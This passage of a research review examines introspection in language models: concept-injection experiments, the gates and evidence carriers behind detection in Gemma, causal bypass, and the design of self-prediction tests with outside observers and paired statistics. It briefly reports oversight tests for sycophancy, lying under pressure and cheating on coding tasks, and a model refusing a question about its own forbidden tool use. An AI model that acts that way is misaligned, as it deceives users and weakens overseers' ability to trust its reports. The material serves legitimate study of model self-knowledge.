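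Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened without identifying it. The models then guess what it was, unless the continuing injection causes them to output the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because a made-up explanation follows a real internal signal.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues have evidence that Gemma-3-27B's correct answers involve more than this push. The injection produced the right word 31.3% of the time when they asked the model about an injected thought, but only 3.3% of the time when they asked for the first word that came to mind. The first-word question may have been too easy to answer with a stock word or something the grey image suggested. Asking the model to guess what thought another model had received would be a closer control.

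### How detection works in Gemma

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B detects 500 concepts. They used transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate parts of a network and break their computation into simpler features.

They found a group of features, called gates, that make the model answer no. The gates are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many of the features they call evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and so allow the model to say yes. Some evidence carriers respond to a theme, such as geology when the concept is granite, while others are more general. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect.

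To test this account, Macar and colleagues reset 200 gates to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Resetting the gates had less effect on whether the model could name the injected concept. When the researchers supplied the claim that it had detected an injection, the model still named the concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset. Naming seems to rely mostly on other features in later layers, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

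Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered a detection. The detection mechanism is therefore more than a simple switch that some concepts happen to push towards yes. With such a switch, injecting the opposite of a vector that triggers a detection should push the answer towards no.

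Zou and colleagues also found a group of components that determine whether a model reports an injection, but theirs were attention heads, which mattered little in Macar and colleagues' study. This may be because the tasks differed. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at a single earlier word, so attention had to carry the information to the end of the prompt, whereas in the standard experiment the injection is still present at the end.

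Models learn to distinguish trials with and without an injection during the training that turns them into assistants. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to almost zero after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

The same training may also hide part of the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that drives refusals. This raised detection of fairly weak injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a vector trained on this task raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Detection rates measured with ordinary prompts may therefore greatly understate what models can detect.

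### Causal bypass

Morris and Plunkett's worry about causal bypass applies to injections as well as to finetuned preferences, because an injection can change a report without acting through the state the report describes. For example, a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely everywhere, including in the answer to a question about thoughts. The yes-or-no part of Lindsey's question is less open to this objection, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider it the strongest existing test against causal bypass.

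Training can also produce causal bypass. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) finetuned models to report simple quantities inside themselves, such as one neuron's activation at a particular word. Each model took two tests. In the test with natural values, the model read new text and reported the neuron's activation. In the test with swapped values, software replaced the activation with another number while the model was reading, and the correct answer was the new number.

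After ordinary finetuning, the models reported natural values accurately but often failed to report swapped ones. The failure was worst for neurons in late layers and for words far from the question. The models had apparently learned to predict the neuron's value from the text or from related hidden states, the same kind of clue that Singh and colleagues' classifiers had used.

Tang and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of value, minimising

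$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{swapped}}$$

plus a term that kept the models' ordinary behaviour from changing much. Each $L$ measures the error on one kind of value, and $w$ sets their relative importance. Reports of swapped values improved greatly. Reports of natural values improved only slightly on familiar text, but more on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. This makes sense, because clues learned from English text are unreliable elsewhere, while a model that reads the neuron itself does not need them. The ability carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers that the training had not covered.

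Tang and colleagues count a report as faithful only if the model succeeds with both natural and swapped values. A model that succeeded only with swapped values might just be detecting anomalies. They also compared the attention heads involved in reporting natural and swapped values. The heads overlapped, but those that mattered most for swapped values accounted for only part of the reports of natural values. Concept injection tests only planted states, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can report the states it has in normal use.

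*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) trained models to report internal states that occur in normal use. Many recent models contain groups of small subnetworks called experts, and each layer sends a word to only a few of them. Geiping asked models which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. One model has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities. Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection because anyone with access to the network can check the answers.

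A correct answer does not rule out causal bypass here either, because a model might learn which expert usually handles the word "cat" and answer from the word alone. Geiping therefore requires the report to change when the state changes, even if the text stays the same. He also recommends training on the model's current states, because labels from an earlier version may no longer describe its hidden states, and the model could then match them only by using clues in the text.

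### Why privileged self-access may not be enough

Singh and colleagues accept that a model needs privileged self-access to detect an injection, because there is no sign of the injection in the text. They doubt that detection also involves a second-order representation, which they further require for introspection in a strong sense.

They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, using information that no reader of the text has. But it does not represent the hidden state as a hidden state, any more than a smoke alarm has a concept of fire. Every answer a language model gives depends on its hidden states. Nobody calls it introspection when a model judges whether a film review is positive, though the model does this by reading its own representation of the review's tone.

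Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with computer programs. Any program uses the values in its memory, but some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. The question is whether language models do anything similar.

Current models do not seem to follow a rule as simple as the one in the example. Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100 random vectors, even though Lindsey made them as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. Gemma-3-27B reported none of 150 random vectors that were as large as its concept vectors. A rule based on size alone would have treated random and concept vectors alike. But a more complicated rule could combine thousands of weak signals without representing anything about the model's own states. The evidence carriers and gates in Gemma could work this way. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence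 for his fourth criterion.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspective access if the anomaly is internal and the report is more than a direct translation of it. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "introspection" should imply. Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would make second-order representation more likely, though they don't claim to have a decisive test for it. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as expressing doubt about an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from its usual trigger. For example, if a model appears to detect tampering by the size of its hidden states, they can test it with large unaltered states and with alterations that don't change the size.

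Other theories of self-knowledge, such as Carruthers's, require less. Comșa and Shanahan had such theories in mind when they chose their lightweight definition. The philosopher Alex Byrne holds that people often find out what they believe by thinking about the world. For example, someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain looks at the clouds instead of searching her mind.

A model could meet such a standard by inference. The model is told in the prompt that a researcher sometimes injects thoughts, so if its processing is disturbed in a way that the text doesn't account for, it can reasonably conclude that a thought was injected. The model would still be using evidence that outside observers lack, so it could have a self-advantage. Singh and colleagues recognise this view, but think that terms such as "introspective awareness" suggest a dedicated ability to inspect hidden states.

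For someone who only wants a warning of tampering, the rates of missed injections and false alarms matter more than how the model produces the warning. The mechanism matters if they also want to rely on the model's reports about its confidence or its reasons. A general ability to represent its own states might help the model with those reports too, but a rule that detects disturbances would not.

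## What should a convincing test include?

Most positive results on privileged self-access could have another explanation, because the observers had less information than the model, less practice or a very different network. A single experiment could remove most of these differences. Suppose researchers want to find out whether a model can predict which of its answers it will abandon when a user disputes them.

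### Choosing what to predict

This behaviour is easy to measure. The researchers ask the model a question, record its answer, send a fixed objection such as "I think that's wrong" and check whether the answer changes. Predicting it is also a demanding test, because Binder and colleagues found that their models could not predict whether "Are you sure?" would make them change their answers.

A model may keep its answer after an objection in one run and change it in the next, so researchers have to repeat the objection many times. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each prompt in their evaluation data. With 30 runs, a measured rate typically differs from the true rate by up to 9 percentage points by chance.

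Each test item could then pair an exchange in which the model usually gives in with one in which it usually holds firm, with measured rates of giving in at least 40 points apart. A gap that large almost certainly reflects a real difference. The model would have to say which of its two answers it is more likely to abandon. Guessing would score 50%, and the model could not answer by simply denying that it ever gives in. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, the answers correlated with the models' actual behaviour at 0.22 on average, compared with 0.04 for direct self-reports.

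The researchers should keep pairs on which several other models are split, so that general knowledge is not enough. Those models must not serve as observers, because selecting pairs this way would put them at a disadvantage.

The researchers should try out their wording on one part of the data, then settle all their methods, including how they count refusals, before they score the rest. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its use of forbidden tools when reasoning was off, but answered it when reasoning was on. If refusals counted as wrong answers, turning reasoning on could seem to improve self-knowledge.

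### Keeping the report apart from the behaviour

The model should make its prediction in a new conversation that contains both questions, its answers and the objections, but not its reactions to the objections. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) similarly separates confidence ratings from answers, by asking a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly in a prompt that never asks for the answer.

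Written reasoning would undo this separation, because the model could write out its reaction and then take its answer from that text. The researchers should either switch reasoning off or show it to the observers.

If researchers finetune the model to predict its own behaviour, they need to measure that behaviour again afterwards. The observers should then train on examples from the finetuned model, and on as many as the model itself was trained on.

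### Six observers

| Observer | What it uses | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the target gives in on each subject | The model knows only what usually happens |
| Input-only classifier | The text of the items and the target's behaviour on training items | Clues in the wording are enough |
| Generic-subject question | The target's answer about AI systems in general | The model describes chatbots, not itself |
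| Peer model | The same text and the same training examples | Any capable model could work it out |
| Near-copy | The same text and examples, with almost the same weights | A similar network would answer the same way |
| Analyst with the full record | Everything the target did outside the test | The model's past behaviour gives the answer away |

These comparisons differ in strength. The target also answers the generic-subject question and may use private information there too, so a tie on that question is weaker evidence against self-access than a tie with the peer model. The near-copy is the hardest comparison to beat, as Song, Mahowald and Hu intended.

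A test can use an earlier version of the target model as a near-copy for comparison. *Introspective Coupling* examined cases where the two versions behaved differently, and found that the current version's explanations matched its own behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. General resemblance between the versions cannot explain this result. But the effect reversed when training did nothing to keep the model's behaviour close to the earlier version's.

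Observers should not be allowed to run the target on the test items, because they could then see the answers directly. Karvonen and colleagues gave their predictors read-only access for this reason. Observers should be free to study as much of the target's other behaviour as they like. Singh and colleagues point out that even the randomly assigned preferences in the study by Plunkett and colleagues were private only from an observer confined to one conversation. An observer who could sample the model's choices could estimate those preferences.

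Since the definition proposed by Song and colleagues limits the observer's computation, the researchers should also publish how much each observer used.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) illustrates how much a test's result can depend on the observer. The study gave Qwen3.6-27B an extra role that answers questions about what the model did as an assistant. The assistant never sees these answers. On tests for behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the extra role had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper interprets as evidence that privileged access helps.

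However, a more capable outside model that read the transcripts without such training reached 0.828, so the extra role's lead over the best observer was 0.079 rather than 0.223. The transcripts also came from Qwen before the training, so the extra role was judging a near-copy of itself. On transcripts from the trained version, the extra role scored 0.899 and the outside model 0.848. None of the observers was a near-copy of Qwen, so the remaining lead could come from the extra role's resemblance to the model it judged.

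### Counting the disputed items

Suppose the test has 1,000 items, and the model is right on 700 and the best observer on 660. The two scores alone do not show how certain the difference is. For that, the researchers need to know how often the two were right on the same items:

| | Observer right | Observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 580 | 120 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 220 |

Only the 200 items that one of them got right and the other got wrong affect the difference. If $b$ is the number that only the model got right, $c$ the number that only the observer got right and $n$ the number of items, the self-advantage and its standard error are

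$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{120-80}{1000} = 0.04, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.014$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 1.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of items would give an interval from −0.1 to 8.1, which includes zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the paired calculation a "free" reduction in uncertainty, which occurs because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

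With 200 items in the same proportions, only the model would be right on 24 and only the observer on 16. The self-advantage would still be 4 points, but the interval would run from about −2.2 to 10.2.

McNemar's test uses the same disputed items to calculate how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if the model and the observer were equally good. For a split of 120 to 80, the probability is about 0.005. For 24 to 16, it is 0.27 by the exact version of the test and 0.21 by the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too conservative and preferred the mid-p version or the ordinary approximation. The choice makes little difference with hundreds of disputed items.

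Researchers can use the software library *evalci* (2026) to calculate beforehand how many items they need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size. If a fifth of the items are disputed, the usual formula for paired data gives about 980 items for a gap of 4 points and 3,900 for a gap of 2. A formula that ignores the pairing would give about 2,130 for the 4-point gap.

This assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the 1,000 items were really 200 items in five wordings each, and neither the model nor the observer ever changed its choice between wordings. The experiment would contain no more information than 200 items, so the correct interval would be the wide one. Calculating the uncertainty from whole groups of related items, as evalci does by resampling groups, accounts for this dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)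 cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Deciding in advance what would count against self-access

Before they see the results, the researchers should write down what each possible result would mean. For example, they might claim a self-advantage only if the whole 95% interval lies above zero for every observer, and accept that there is no useful self-advantage if the interval for the best observer ends below 2 points. Any other result would be inconclusive. If the interval for one observer ran from 1.2 to 6.8, it would meet the first condition for that observer. An interval from −2.2 to 10.2 would be inconclusive.

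Evidence against self-access takes more data than people might expect. If the model and the observer had the same score but disagreed on a fifth of the items, the test would need about 1,920 items to narrow the interval for the difference between their scores to 2 points on either side. The researchers should also use the development data to choose the best observer. If they choose the one that scores highest on the test items, luck will probably have raised its score, and the self-advantage will look too small.

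If a test finds no self-advantage, researchers should also check that it can detect one where it exists. They could ask the same models to predict the second letter of the next word the target would write. Binder and colleagues found that models had a large advantage over different models in predicting their own answers on this task. If the target does no better than the peer model here either, the training or the questions may be at fault.

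### Adding confidence

The researchers can also ask the model how confident it is in each prediction. To test whether that confidence contains private information, they have the observer rate the same 1,000 predictions, 700 of which were right. They then calculate the area under the type-2 ROC curve for each set of ratings.

If the area is 0.72 for the model and 0.68 for the observer, the self-advantage in confidence is 0.04. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.07, assuming the errors in the two areas have a correlation of 0.5. Resampling the items would give a more reliable interval because it doesn't require assuming a correlation.

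Letting the model and the observer each rate their own predictions would be less fair. The model made 300 mistakes and the observer 340, partly on different items, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. Meta-$d'$ would not solve this, because it does not compare one rater with another.

The two sets of ratings also have to come from the same method. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) says that the way researchers estimate confidence may be a major source of inconsistency between studies. The extra role in Qwen had an area of 0.907 when the researchers read probabilities directly from the network's output. When it reasoned first and then stated a probability, its area was 0.823, practically the same as the 0.822 for an outside model that used the same method.

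Even if the model's ratings are worse than the observer's, researchers should check whether adding them to the observer's ratings improves predictions on new items.

### Predicting behaviour in later sessions

A proposal posted on an online forum in August 2026 would extend the comparison over time. It is meant for systems with lasting memory, in which software typically saves notes from one conversation and supplies them to the model in later ones. The system predicts what it will do in future sessions, such as whether it will decline a certain request or hold a position under pressure. Outside observers predict the same behavior from the system's transcripts, which give them more of its history than it carries. After those sessions, judges score all the predictions without knowing who made each one.

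The proposal has not been tested. Its author estimated about a 65% chance that the system would beat the observers, and about a 70% chance that its lead would shrink as the interval grew.

The author also says that experiments on machine introspection lack outside observers. This claim is based on 101 posts under one topic label on the same forum, 22 of which the author classed as about language models. It does not hold for the wider literature. Binder and colleagues used outside observers in 2024. Song and colleagues compared models with one another in 2025, as did Song, Mahowald and Hu. Mayne and colleagues, and Moran and Whiting, did so in the first half of 2026, and Karvonen and colleagues did so in the same month as the proposal.

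The proposal says nobody has run such a test because almost no system has lasting memory. But a model without memory can already predict in one conversation what it will do in another, since its weights stay the same. With memory, the system's notes, and therefore its behaviour, could change between the two conversations.

It also means a prediction can come true because the system made it. A system that has noted it will decline a request may decline to stay consistent with its notes. *CaliMem* (2026) provides some evidence that stored predictions affect what a system does later. It describes a data-analysis agent that predicts the result of each experiment, compares the prediction with the outcome and revises its notes. On two biology tasks, adding predictions to the memory improved the agent's results by 0.54 and 1.65 points over memory alone.

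The forum proposal would keep the predictions out of the system's memory so that they don't become self-fulfilling. A more thorough solution is to copy the system before asking it anything. One copy makes the predictions, and another goes on to the later sessions without receiving the prediction questions. A third copy could make predictions and keep them in memory, to measure how strong the self-fulfilling effect is.

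If the developer updates the model between the prediction and the later sessions, the researchers will be comparing one model's predictions with another's behaviour, so the proposal requires a fixed version. If the researchers cannot keep the version fixed, they can repeat a set of items at the start and the end to look for changes. Two safeguards from *A Calibrated Instrument* are useful here: comparing two samples from the same model, which should reveal no difference, and testing whether any difference is small enough to ignore.

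Updating the system before the prediction would favour it over the observers. If the system simulates its own answers, its predictions will reflect the new behaviour immediately, while the observers' record will be outdated and they will need fresh transcripts. Even without an update, the system may save something in its notes that nobody could have foreseen, which could shrink its lead over the observers over time without any loss of self-knowledge.

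The system might beat the observers only because it has a good record of its past behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that looking up such a record could let a system describe itself accurately without any introspective mechanism. If the record is text, researchers can test for this by giving all of it to the peer model and the near-copy. If the peer model then does as well as the target, the record explains the target's success. Researchers can also take the record away from the target, and if its performance doesn't drop, the record contributed nothing.

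People often predict what a colleague will do from what she has done before, so a system could correctly predict its own future choice without self-knowledge. According to the proposal, a correct prediction must come from self-knowledge because the choice cannot be found in any existing text. Better evidence would be that the system predicts its choices more accurately than observers who had the same notes, which would suggest that its weights contain useful information the observers lacked. Lindsey already interprets self-prediction results in roughly this way. But even a large lead would not show that the system can report its current states, because the future choice has no hidden state at the time of the prediction. To test that, experimenters would still have to measure a current state or plant one.
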